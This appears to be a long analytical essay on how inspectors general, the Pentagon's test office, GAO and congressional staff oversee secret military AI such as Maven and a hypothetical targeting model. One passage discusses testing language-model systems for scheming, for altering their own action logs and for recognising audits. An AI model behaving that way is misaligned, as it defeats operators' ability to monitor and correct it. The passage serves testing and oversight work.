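The NSA's office went long periods without a confirmed head. Kevin Gerrity became acting inspector general after Storch left for the Pentagon in December 2022, and still held that role in the spring of 2025. A year later, as deputy inspector general, he introduced NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026). A temporary head can issue the same reports but would probably be weaker in a serious dispute with the agency's director. NGA's office had an inspector general, Michael Boehman, when it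 completed the Maven evaluation.

### Seventeen months on Maven

The Pentagon founded Maven in April 2017 to help analysts get through drone video. NGA took over its imagery work in December 2022, and the Pentagon's AI office took the rest. In November 2023 Maven became a programme of record, which gave it a regular place in the defence budget.

The Pentagon's and NGA's inspectors general announced their evaluation on 9 September 2024. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop for *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration* that the Pentagon's office had started it on its own initiative. It was the office's third evaluation of Maven, after a 2019 report on the programme's early development and a 2022 report on aspects of its contracts. The new evaluation's objective was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its own work and supplied it to the rest of the military. A tool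 could do well on integration even if it often misidentified civilian vehicles as weapons.

Maven grew a great deal during the 17 months the evaluators worked. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, the software through which commanders use much of Maven, from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. NATO bought its own version that spring. NGA reorganised in October 2025 and moved many staff to a new campus in St Louis. Neither inspector general has published how often Maven's models were retrained during the evaluation or which versions the evaluators examined. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved Maven off Anthropic's models, so at least one part of the system changed within seven months of the report.

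The two offices issued the report on 10 February 2026. The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists one recommendation, which it marks as not "significant", and has the words "Report is Classified" in place of the text. But NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarizes the evaluation, which found that NGA had made significant progress, had followed departmental policies, and had begun to use Maven operationally among its analysts and in the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

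The inspectors general also found that NGA had no formal process for standardising or prioritising Maven's AI capabilities. They recommended that NGA write one, with milestones, a plan for maintaining Maven, and a procedure for handling requests for new capabilities. This was their only recommendation, and they seem to have come across the problem along the way, since they said it was outside the evaluation's scope.

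The published summary gives no error rate and doesn't indicate that anyone tested Maven on images with known answers. The classified report might include an error rate and such a test, but the evaluation's objective didn't call for either. If the evaluators had found that Maven often misidentified people or vehicles, they would probably have made a recommendation about it.

In June 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began a follow-up on open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the one on Maven. The inspector general can close the Maven recommendation once NGA has documented the process and put it into use, even if nobody has tested Maven.

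Inspectors general can also work much faster. In March 2026 the NGA inspector general's office started two "management alerts", one on the agency's support to targeting and one on its support to the combatant commands, and expected to finish both by May. The office classified their objectives, so outsiders cannot tell whether either involves Maven.

### What the other AI audits examined

The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, passed in December 2022, required inspectors general across the intelligence agencies to audit their agencies' use of AI within two years. Congress mainly wanted the agencies to adopt AI faster, so the auditors had to report on efforts to acquire AI, compliance with the law's provisions, and any barriers to "accelerated adoption". They also had to assess whether those efforts followed the Director of National Intelligence's guidance, which covers accuracy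 and reliability among other subjects. The law didn't require them to measure any model's accuracy.

DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration...* (2024) assessed the department's intelligence office against 13 of the law's requirements. The office had met one, by appointing an official to lead its work on AI. It could not meet 11 of the others until the Director of National Intelligence acted, for instance by issuing policies. The last requirement was a report to Congress on the office's AI efforts. The office could have written this by itself but had not finished it more than a year after the deadline.

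The auditors left out AI that other intelligence agencies pay the department's national laboratories to build. These laboratories employ many of the government's best scientists, so the excluded systems may include some of the most technically interesting ones.

DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a similar structure. The Justice Department's auditors interviewed staff, read policies and checked 15 provisions. Ten of these had to wait for the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI had completed three of the other five, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office had completed four. That office had one AI tool, which another intelligence agency provided. The auditors thought it should explore AI more actively because so much of its work was manual.

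The FBI said that commercial products may contain AI whose presence a buyer cannot verify without technical details, which the FBI typically doesn't get. An auditor who started from the FBI's AI inventory could miss such a product.

The Pentagon's evaluators originally planned for their 2024 review of its AI office to also examine how the office acquired and developed AI products. They dropped that part when they saw how far behind the office was on policy, and said they would consider returning to it later. They found more than 60 official documents still assigned to four organisations that had merged into the AI office in 2022. The new draft policy documents dealt with only six of these documents.

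The joint review of the NSA most resembled the Maven evaluation because it also concerned AI in daily use on secret intelligence. The Pentagon's inspector general had announced its own review in August 2020, then ended it and started a joint one with the NSA's inspector general a year later (*Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). An official called the joint review a better use of taxpayers' money, Nextgov reported in *NSA, DOD Watchdogs Partner to Complete Joint Evaluation of Certain Federal AI Use* (2021). The ACLU (2024) said in a records request that the reasons for the change were unclear.

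The two offices issued the classified *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2022. DoD OIG's web page for the report now links to a copy in the office's reading room for released records. According to NSA OIG, the evaluators found that the agency needed a better inventory of its AI and clearer requirements for documenting AI tools. They made two recommendations to the agency and one to the Defense Department. The NSA's own mandated audit, more than two years later, also concerned governance and controls.

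In these public accounts, the auditors checked whether agencies had appointed officials, written policies, filed reports and listed their tools. None of the accounts describes an auditor testing a model. Some of the checks are still useful, because an auditor can't demand the weights of a model that is missing from the inventory, and can't know what a tool should do unless someone has written it down.

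Findings about governance also last longer than test results, because an error rate applies to only one version of a system. If the Air Force has no rule requiring a test of Gannet before each release, that remains true however often the contractor retrains the system.

### Where the method fails for a learned system

An agency can follow every rule and still use a bad model. Suppose the Air Force requires a test before each release of Gannet, and the contractor retrains it every month. After 17 months, an inspector general finds 17 signed test reports, each showing a better score than the last. But the contractor used the same 200 pictures every time and kept whichever version scored highest on them. Gannet may have improved on those pictures without getting any better at finding launchers in new ones. The reports would still meet the Air Force's requirement, so to discover the problem,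 the evaluators would have to ask whether the contractor had used the test pictures to choose between versions, and then test Gannet on pictures the contractor had never seen.

Interviews won't help if the contractor's engineers don't know that Gannet relies on trees. In a fraud investigation, somebody usually knows what happened and the investigator has to get them to reveal it, but there may be nobody who knows what a learned system relies on.

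Agencies can also be slow to carry out recommendations. The NSA's inspector general reported that 228 recommendations were open at the end of March 2025, the oldest from 2011. A delay of even a year would matter more for a frequently retrained model than for an accounting procedure, because the agency would be using many new versions in the meantime.

Inspectors general can bring in people who know how to test models. By law, the president must choose the Intelligence Community's inspector general for demonstrated ability in fields such as accounting, law, management or investigation, along with experience in intelligence or national security. Computer science and statistics aren't on the list, but the inspector general doesn't have to do the testing personally. The office can hire its own staff and take on temporary experts, whose daily pay is limited to a rate tied to the top of the ordinary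 civil service scale. That rate is well under $1,000 a day, far less than leading AI companies pay. If Congress has provided the money, the office can also contract with private organisations or other public agencies for studies and analyses, and the provision on contracts doesn't mention the same pay limit.

Inspectors general already do something very similar with accounts. NGA OIG hires an independent accounting firm to audit the agency's financial statements every year. For 2025, the firm declined to give an opinion because the agency could not supply enough evidence, and NGA OIG published that result. Nearly all of the 39 new recommendations the office counted in the six months to March 2026 concerned the agency's finances. Specialists could examine Gannet in the same way, and could publicly decline to vouch for it if the Air Force withheld its weights or field footage.

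This seems the most promising way to improve what inspectors general do with AI, but accountants have two advantages over specialists examining a targeting model. Congress requires the audit of NGA's accounts every year, so the inspector general doesn't have to choose it over other work. Accountants also have generally accepted principles for judging accounts. The specialists have no equally settled standard for how many pictures to use, how closely the pictures must resemble the battlefield, or how many missed launchers are too many. They would have to defend those choices to an agency that knew its operations much better than they did.

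An inspector general's office that could not find enough cleared specialists could still ask whether the Pentagon's test office had tested the system, and could read the results.

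## The Pentagon's independent test office

An inspector general who wants to know how often Gannet misses a launcher may be able to find out from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Director's office, known as DOT&E, oversees field tests in which ordinary troops use the military's new weapons and equipment. Its cleared staff can examine secret test data, but the office has had far fewer staff since 2025.

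### Why Congress wanted separate testers

The military services test the weapons they buy, and an officer whose career depends on a programme has reason to prefer an easy test. In 1983 Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), supported a bill to create an independent director of testing. Its testimony on the bill, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, warned that the Pentagon's summaries for Congress left out test results and known weaknesses.

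The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5. In a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of the two Armed Services Committees trace the vote to scandals such as the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. GAO later described a more general problem in which conflicts of interest among the people buying weapons had led to inadequate tests, and the military had fielded systems that performed poorly.

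Developers still do their own testing, called developmental testing, to find and fix faults. Gannet's engineers might run it on stored footage, see that it misses launchers in snow, and retrain it. Operational testing comes later, and Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Gannet could pass every laboratory test and still fail the operational test if tired analysts at a forward base cannot keep up with its flags.

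The Director may advise developmental testers but may not take charge of their work, so the office never has to judge a test it ran itself. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The Director can speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and the staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons.

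### One test from plan to report

Suppose the Air Force wants to buy Gannet for all its drone units. The testing law applies automatically only to major programmes. Gannet may be too cheap to count as one, but the Director can designate it as major.

The Air Force then writes a test plan. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, the plan must cover objectives, measures of performance, the data testers will collect and the conditions for starting and ending each phase. Gannet's plan might call for 200 hours of flights over three kinds of terrain, with real launchers hidden among trucks. DOT&E's action officer, the employee who follows the programme, might notice that every flight takes place in clear weather and ask for changes. The Air Force cannot begin the test until the Director has approved the plan and its funding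 in writing. The money comes from Gannet's own budget, which gives the programme's managers a reason to want a small test.

The Air Force's operational testers run the trial while DOT&E's observers watch the preparations and the flights. The contractor's employees may not take part unless the military plans to have them operate or support the system in combat. The contractor's engineers retrain Gannet every month, so they might well qualify. Even then, the U.S. Code bars the contractor from helping to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance.

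Afterwards the Director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether its results show that the system is effective and suitable for combat. Even if Gannet found every launcher in the trial, the Director could call the test inadequate because none of the launchers moved. The Secretary and the congressional defence committees receive the same report. The Secretary may attach comments for the committees but cannot change the text.

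The Pentagon cannot decide to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batch of a new weapon, until the committees have the report. But the Director cannot block a purchase over bad results. The Secretary can still buy Gannet after reading that it doesn't work, but Congress will have the same report.

The rule on production also suits missiles better than software. A factory may need years to produce missiles in quantity, while the Air Force could copy Gannet to every drone unit in an afternoon. If the Pentagon puts a system into use before the production decision, the law requires the Director to report as soon as practicable afterwards, by which time officers might have been acting on Gannet's flags for months.

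### What changes for a learned system

Testers can reasonably assume that an artillery gun accurate at 10 and 20 kilometres will also be accurate at 15. They cannot extrapolate this way with Gannet, because it might work in snow and in forests but fail in snowy forests. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, three altitudes and two kinds of camouflage make 72 combinations. Testing each with ten sightings of a launcher would take 720 sightings, more than most field trials could stage, and ten per combination is still too few to measure a low error rate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

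Replaying recorded drone footage is a cheap way to cover more combinations, but the enemy in a recording cannot react to being watched, and the contractor may have used the same footage in training. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation also does not meet the legal requirement for an operational test. It would probably be best to use recordings to find the conditions where Gannet seems weakest, then use the expensive flights to test those.

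The testers would need the training data to know which recordings were new to Gannet. The Director has a right to all records and data "in the Department of Defense" that the work requires, but it is less clear that this covers footage on a contractor's servers. An Air Force office has already told GAO that industry's proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of a GAO review.

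Testers also have to measure the people who use the system. The security think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not track how well it performs in operations. On the earlier figures, Gannet flags 98 launchers and 1,998 other vehicles out of 100,000. An officer who correctly rejects 95% of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones would recommend strikes on about 88 launchers and 100 other vehicles. If a more tired or trusting officer rejects only 80% of the wrong flags, the number of other vehicles rises to about 400, although Gannet has not changed. Even at 30 seconds a flag, checking all 2,096 flags would take more than 17 hours.

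A good trial would therefore use ordinary officers on ordinary shifts, with some working without Gannet for comparison. But officers may check Gannet's flags less carefully after seeing it proved right for months, and a two-week trial would be too short to show this.

Gannet's accuracy can also drift after the trial as the enemy, the weather or the cameras change. Checking the vehicles it flags would reveal a rise in false alarms but not missed launchers. Checking a random sample of all vehicles would reveal both, but launchers are so rare that analysts would have to check about 1,000 vehicles to find one. It would be easier to drive a few launchers past the drones now and then, without telling the operators, and count how many Gannet flags.

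Updates are harder because nobody can run a full operational test every month. Testers could run the old and new versions on the same footage and review the vehicles on which the versions disagree. If the versions differ on 300 vehicles out of 50,000, a few analysts can check all 300 in a day or two. They would learn what the retraining had changed, but not which mistakes the two versions share. Testers should keep some of the footage secret from the contractor and replace it regularly. They could then save full field tests for bigger changes, such as a new sensor or a new underlying model.

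The Pentagon began writing rules for this kind of testing recently. In 2023 a National Academies study for the Air Force concluded that the service lacked established methods for testing AI and should put a senior leader in charge of developing them. In December 2024 DOT&E issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), its first manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, along with a general instruction on operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February. Testers need people, test ranges and access to data to carry out the procedures in these documents.

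Systems built on commercial language models need further tests. Apollo Research has proposed adding to the existing tests for two of the Pentagon's AI principles, reliability and governability. A reliable system works safely and effectively in its intended uses, and a governable one lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch it off. Apollo recommends testing whether a model schemes, meaning it secretly pursues aims its operators don't share, and whether the controls around it would still work if it did.

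Testers of a language-model version of Gannet might order it to stop halfway through a search, or give it a chance to alter the log of its own actions. The model might recognise these tests, as it might any other audit, but it would probably be less likely to recognise an operational trial than a laboratory test, because the trial involves real equipment, real users and hours of routine work. However, few trials would last long enough to catch a model that misbehaves only rarely.

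### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after DOT&E issued its AI manual, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also allowed the office 15 military personnel, The Washington Times (2025) reported, and ended its contractor support.

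Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The department has not published that review. Congress asked for a report on how the changes affected testing, but the office had not submitted it by May 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

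GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, is the most detailed public account of what happened next. Civilian posts recovered to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly across teams. The air warfare team, which might oversee Gannet, fell from 14 posts to 4 and then rose to 6. The cyber team fell from 10 to 5 and recovered to 9. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

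Each civilian post had more programmes to cover after the cuts, even though the office's list was shorter. The office had about two programmes on its list for each post before the order, nearly six just after it, and almost four once the number of posts had recovered to 45. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so not every removal was a loss of oversight. The office removed others because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

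Two other changes mattered especially for secret systems. The office lost some of its secure workspace, which made classified oversight harder. It also lost access to test data for about two months because its support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data, had stopped. Without access to earlier test data, a test office can hardly compare this month's version of Gannet with last month's.

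Many newer systems can also bypass the office through the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and early fielding, which the testing law does not explicitly cover. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes, and of classified programmes that don't count as major. This may be the most important gap for secret AI tools, because the Director can choose to oversee such a tool but may not have to.

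GAO found a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. It did not identify a fielded weapon whose faults had gone unnoticed because of the cuts.

All of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July, according to the August letter from Senator Warren's office. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified report each year, but does not explicitly require it to keep the report online.

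Hegseth defended faster fielding in a November 2025 speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Defense News. He argues that troops are also in danger when a useful weapon arrives late. This argument has some force for AI, because models improve quickly and footage from real operations may be the best data for retraining. A year-long test of Gannet could leave officers using a worse tool in the meantime.

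But early fielding only helps Gannet improve if somebody measures its mistakes and reports them to its developers. That requires more testing by skilled testers after a system enters service. The old arrangements also had weaknesses. In December 2025, GAO found that most of the Pentagon's weapons spending went through programmes whose policies largely omitted leading practices such as involving testers early. Restoring all 126 posts would not fix those policies, though having so few testers makes it difficult to involve them early.

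### GAO's review of ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a year later set six tenets, or priority areas, for applying them. The review covered the military services and five other Pentagon organisations, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and NGA. GAO asked each of the ten organisations about one AI project, and these projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The ten are not a representative sample of the 378 AI projects the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO did not generalise from them.

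Respondents for four of the ten projects said none of the project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified any operational risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. The last answer is probably the most worrying for a learned system. These are survey answers, however, and do not measure how accurate the systems were. They also date from the summer of 2025, more than a year before publication, although GAO updated its summaries of the projects through March 2026.

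According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said its Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team working on a secret targeting tool might therefore have fewer ways to check it than a team working on an unclassified one.

The Pentagon's AI office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026 and thought it was unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. The council that coordinates Responsible AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. By then the department had a new AI strategy, which called for an "AI first" force and said Responsible AI meant using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

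GAO recommended that the council receive a charter and that the Pentagon address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but GAO cannot require it to carry them out. In an earlier review, GAO had recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025.

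### Where GAO's access ends

GAO works for Congress, so no cabinet secretary can dismiss its head or cancel its audits. Many of its auditors hold clearances, and it can issue classified reports to committees. It has a broad legal right to agencies' records and can sue an agency that withholds them.

GAO's position is much weaker with intelligence agencies. It cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In a 2011 directive, the Director of National Intelligence told the agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally excluded reviews of core intelligence work, including collection operations and methods of analysis. GAO could therefore ask NGA whether anyone monitors an AI tool and still have trouble finding out how analysts use that tool in a secret operation. If the CIA ran Gannet, GAO might be able to review only its budget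 and staffing, and perhaps not even those. The intelligence committees would have to send their own staff to read the records.

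## The Senate staff study of CIA detention

Between 2009 and 2014, staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence read the CIA's own records of how it had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. They compared those records with what the agency had told Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. Before they finished, the CIA searched their computers. The study is the fullest publicly known audit of a secret programme by congressional staff.

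### Who in Congress can see secrets

Each chamber has an intelligence committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, and an armed services committee, which oversees the military and would be responsible for Gannet. Members of Congress can see secrets by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances. Intelligence committee staff generally hold Top Secret clearances with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which covers intelligence sources and methods. Only a few armed services staff can usually see special access programs. Aides in members' own offices tend to have less access than committee staff, so a senator on the intelligence committee may rely on a designee on the committee's staff. Udall, a Democratic member, thanked his designee in a Senate speech about the study.

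The most sensitive information reaches even fewer people. A 1980 law lets the president limit advance notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, according to *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013). This "Gang of Eight" consists of both parties' leaders in each chamber and each party's senior member on each intelligence committee. For other sensitive activities, mainly collection programmes, agencies typically brief only the four committee leaders. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) notes that no statute provides for this practice.

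Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in 2006 that the eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. These limits seem to be more a convention than a binding rule, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. A leader briefed on Gannet under these limits would have to work out its false flags in her head and couldn't ask a statistician to check her answer.

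The Pentagon must report on its special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees every year, and notify them 30 days before starting a new one. But the Secretary of Defense can waive parts of the reporting and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

Committees can subpoena records, restrict an agency through its annual budget and authorisation bills and, in the Senate, hold up nominees. They tried all of these over CIA detention. In 2009 the intelligence committee said it would subpoena records with real names and locations left in. The agency agreed to provide them, on conditions, to avoid a long court fight, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014). In 2008 Congress passed an authorisation bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods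 in the Army Field Manual, but President Bush vetoed it. In 2013 Udall questioned Stephen Preston, a former top lawyer at the CIA who had been nominated for a Pentagon post. Preston conceded that the CIA "fell well short" of keeping Congress informed, according to Techdirt's *The Senate Is Sitting On A Devastating Report*.

### Six million pages

The detention programme began in 2002. The committee's leaders first heard about the interrogation techniques that September, after the CIA had used them. Other members did not hear about them until 6 September 2006, a few hours before Bush announced the programme publicly. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

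In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables described the sessions well enough, and offered to let its staff read them. Two staff members spent nights and weekends reading thousands of cables. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, recalled in a Senate speech that they found the interrogations had been far harsher than the CIA had said (Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*). On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

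The committee wanted the documents delivered to its own offices, as in earlier investigations, but the CIA insisted on providing them in a building it leased in northern Virginia. The CIA set up a computer network there called RDINet, with a separate drive for the committee's staff. It hired contractors to read every page several times before the staff could see it. About 6.2 million pages eventually arrived, with no index and in no particular order, and the staff asked for a search tool.

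Feinstein's foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) credits Daniel Jones with leading the work and three colleagues with much of the research and drafting. If the four had divided the pages equally between mid-2009 and the end of 2012, each would have had to read almost 1,800 every working day. Others helped, but the team must have relied heavily on searches. Jones spent more than six years on the study. The CIA put the cost to taxpayers at over $40 million, much of which presumably paid for the contractors and the network.

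The staff interviewed nobody from the CIA. In August 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder widened a criminal inquiry to cover the interrogations, and the agency would not compel employees who might face prosecution to appear before the committee. The Republicans withdrew from the study, and the remaining staff used interviews that the CIA's inspector general and oral history programme had already recorded.

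The committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6 on 13 December 2012. The final version is about 6,700 pages long and is still classified. On 9 December 2014 the committee published its findings and a summary of about 500 pages.

### Comparing the cables with the briefings

The staff compared what the CIA had told its overseers with what its officers had written at the time. For example, the agency had said that its harsh techniques produced intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise, and that this intelligence had stopped attacks. The staff took 20 of the agency's most prominent examples and traced where each piece of information came from and when. In some cases, the success the CIA cited had no connection to anything detainees said. In others, the CIA already had the information from elsewhere, or the detainee had provided it before the CIA used the techniques on him. The Senate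 Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that all 20 examples were wrong in fundamental respects.

| What the CIA told overseers | What the committee found in CIA records |
|---|---|
| It had held fewer than 100 people | It had held at least 119 |
| It had used the harsh techniques on less than a third of them | It had used them on at least 39 |
| Interrogators began with an open, non-threatening approach | They usually began the techniques soon after a detainee arrived |
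| Twenty leading counterterrorism successes depended on the techniques | None of the 20 accounts was accurate |

CIA personnel had also given the agency's inspector general inaccurate information, some of which appeared in his May 2004 review of the programme. The Senate staff could correct this information because they had the cables as well as the agency's account of them.

The Senate staff could do little where the cables were missing. The CIA kept almost no detailed records of interrogations in 2002 at a site the study calls COBALT, where a detainee died that November, probably of hypothermia. Supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing. The committee therefore gives 119 detainees as a minimum and says a full count may be impossible.

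The method worked because CIA officers had written down at the time what they did, and often why, for colleagues who needed to know. Most of them probably never expected a Senate investigator to read these records. Medical staff, interrogators and managers also described some of the same events separately. When the agency later gave Congress a different version, the Senate staff could check it against the records.

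### The search of the committee's computers

In 2010 the staff found drafts of what became known as the Panetta review, after Leon Panetta, then CIA director. CIA employees had written it to summarise the records they were giving the committee. Feinstein said it acknowledged significant wrongdoing and agreed with the committee's findings, including some that the CIA officially disputed in June 2013.

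Most of the drafts later disappeared from the staff's system. In 2010 the CIA had taken back 926 documents, according to its accountability board, which said that employees had released them by mistake before checking whether the president might claim executive privilege. This time the staff blacked out sensitive names and locations in a printed portion of the review and took it to a safe in the Senate.

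The CIA considered the review privileged and outside the scope of the study. Feinstein replied that the staff had found it with the agency's own search tool. According to emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015), the inspector general found that the tool had failed to enforce access limits from 2009 to April 2013 but saw no evidence that the staff had deliberately exploited the fault. A CIA security team, however, concluded that someone had gone directly to the restricted folder and copied the files. The public record doesn't establish how the staff got them.

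In January 2014 two CIA lawyers suspected that the staff had the review and told three IT employees to look for it on the committee's drive. On 14 January the agency's director, John Brennan, ordered the inquiry to stop, but the Office of Security then ran a keyword search of all the Democratic staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The acting general counsel later reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. He had been chief lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme, and the study mentions him more than 1,600 times. Feinstein called his report a potential effort to intimidate her staff.

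The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that all five employees had improperly accessed the committee's drive or caused others to do so, and that the three IT employees had not been candid when questioned. It also found that the crime report was based on inaccurate information. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. Brennan apologised to Feinstein and convened the accountability board to consider discipline.

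The board largely cleared the five. It found no signed agreement on when the CIA could look at the committee's drive, and pointed out that users saw a warning at each login to expect no privacy. The board accepted that reviewing the emails was inappropriate, but said that only five emails were involved, none of any consequence. *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), a longer version of the CIA inspector general's findings, relies on letters from 2009 in which both sides treated the drive as off limits to the CIA except for IT administration. Those letters support the inspector general on what the two sides intended, but the board was right that they had not agreed what to do about a suspected security breach.

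### What the CIA and the Republicans disputed

The agency's official response, CIA (2013), agreed that the CIA had been unprepared to hold prisoners, had never independently analysed whether the techniques worked, and had let the contractors who designed the techniques help assess them. But it maintained that the programme had produced unique intelligence, and denied that the agency had deliberately misled anyone. It said that nobody would ever know whether the detainees would have provided the same information without the harsh techniques.

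The CIA also criticised the study's method. The staff had relied entirely on documents and, in the CIA's view, seemed not to understand some of the ways the agency uses intelligence. The CIA thought the study, at nearly 6,000 pages, was too long to check in full in the time available, so it assigned a small group to review only the 20 conclusions and the 20 examples.

Six Republican senators made a similar case in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014)). They complained that the staff had initially requested the emails of only 64 people, although the programme had lasted eight years and involved hundreds of government employees. Saxby Chambliss, the committee's vice chairman, said in the Senate that the study was limited to "a cold documentary record" (Congressional Record (2014)).

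Holder closed the criminal inquiry in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study. Feinstein explained the lack of interviews after that by saying the staff had largely finished by then. That may be true of 2012, but the committee revised the summary for another two years. Its staff spent nearly 60 hours in 2013 meeting CIA personnel who had worked on the response, and could presumably have tried to interview people who had run the programme.

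Interviews might have helped answer questions that the cables left open. According to the study, CIA records gave no indication that Abu Zubaydah, the first detainee, provided information on the whereabouts of Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an al-Qaeda member. The Republicans read the cables differently, saying that Abu Zubaydah had identified bin al-Shibh in photographs, placed him in Kandahar in late 2001, and said enough for interrogators to conclude that he was later in Karachi, where he was captured. The cables can show what Abu Zubaydah said and when, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it led to the capture.

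Simpler errors were easier to fix. The inspector general had only heard allegations that interrogators used further unauthorised techniques on one detainee, but the study had stated this as fact. The Republicans checked the source, and the final summary uses the word "allegations".

A narrower audit can include interviews and take much less time. Majority staff of the House Intelligence Committee later reviewed the intelligence agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. They spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, mostly at CIA headquarters, and another 300 on outside research and 20 interviews. They read just over a thousand documents.

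### The fight over publication

The Senate committee voted 11 to 3 on 3 April 2014 to send the summary and findings to the president for declassification. The CIA, the subject of the study, carried out the declassification review. In August Feinstein delayed publication because she thought the redactions obscured evidence for the findings, and publication took another four months. Unredacted's *CIA IG Report Shows Agency Spied on Senate Staff After All* (2014) reported the delay in the same week as the inspector general's conclusions.

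Some redactions were uncontroversial, such as the names of junior CIA officers and of the countries with detention sites, which the committee had agreed from the start to withhold. Other redactions are odder. Readers can learn that contractors made up 85% of the detention unit's workforce in 2008, but not how many people worked there.

In January 2015 the committee's new chair, Richard Burr, who had signed the minority's objections, asked agencies to return their copies of the full study. The Federation of American Scientists' *SSCI Wants Copies of Full Torture Report Returned* (2015) called this short-sighted and probably futile, since the underlying evidence belonged to the agencies. In 2022 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a lawsuit seeking public access to the study for lack of jurisdiction.

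### Reading about a model and running it

Staff of an armed services committee could audit the people responsible for Gannet in much the same way. Suppose the Air Force told Congress that 98% of Gannet's flags were right, while someone admitted in an internal email that fewer than 5% were right in the field. Staff with access to the email would find the contradiction. They might also discover that an engineer had warned about the test pictures and that a manager had told her to stop putting her warnings in writing.

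They would have much more trouble finding out why Gannet flagged a particular truck, because its log would record the picture, the score and the officer's decision but no reason. If Gannet scored 100,000 vehicles a day, a year's log would have 36.5 million entries, nearly six times the number of pages the Senate staff had in Virginia. Nobody can search Gannet's weights for a word like "tree" the way the Senate staff could search the cables for a detainee's name.

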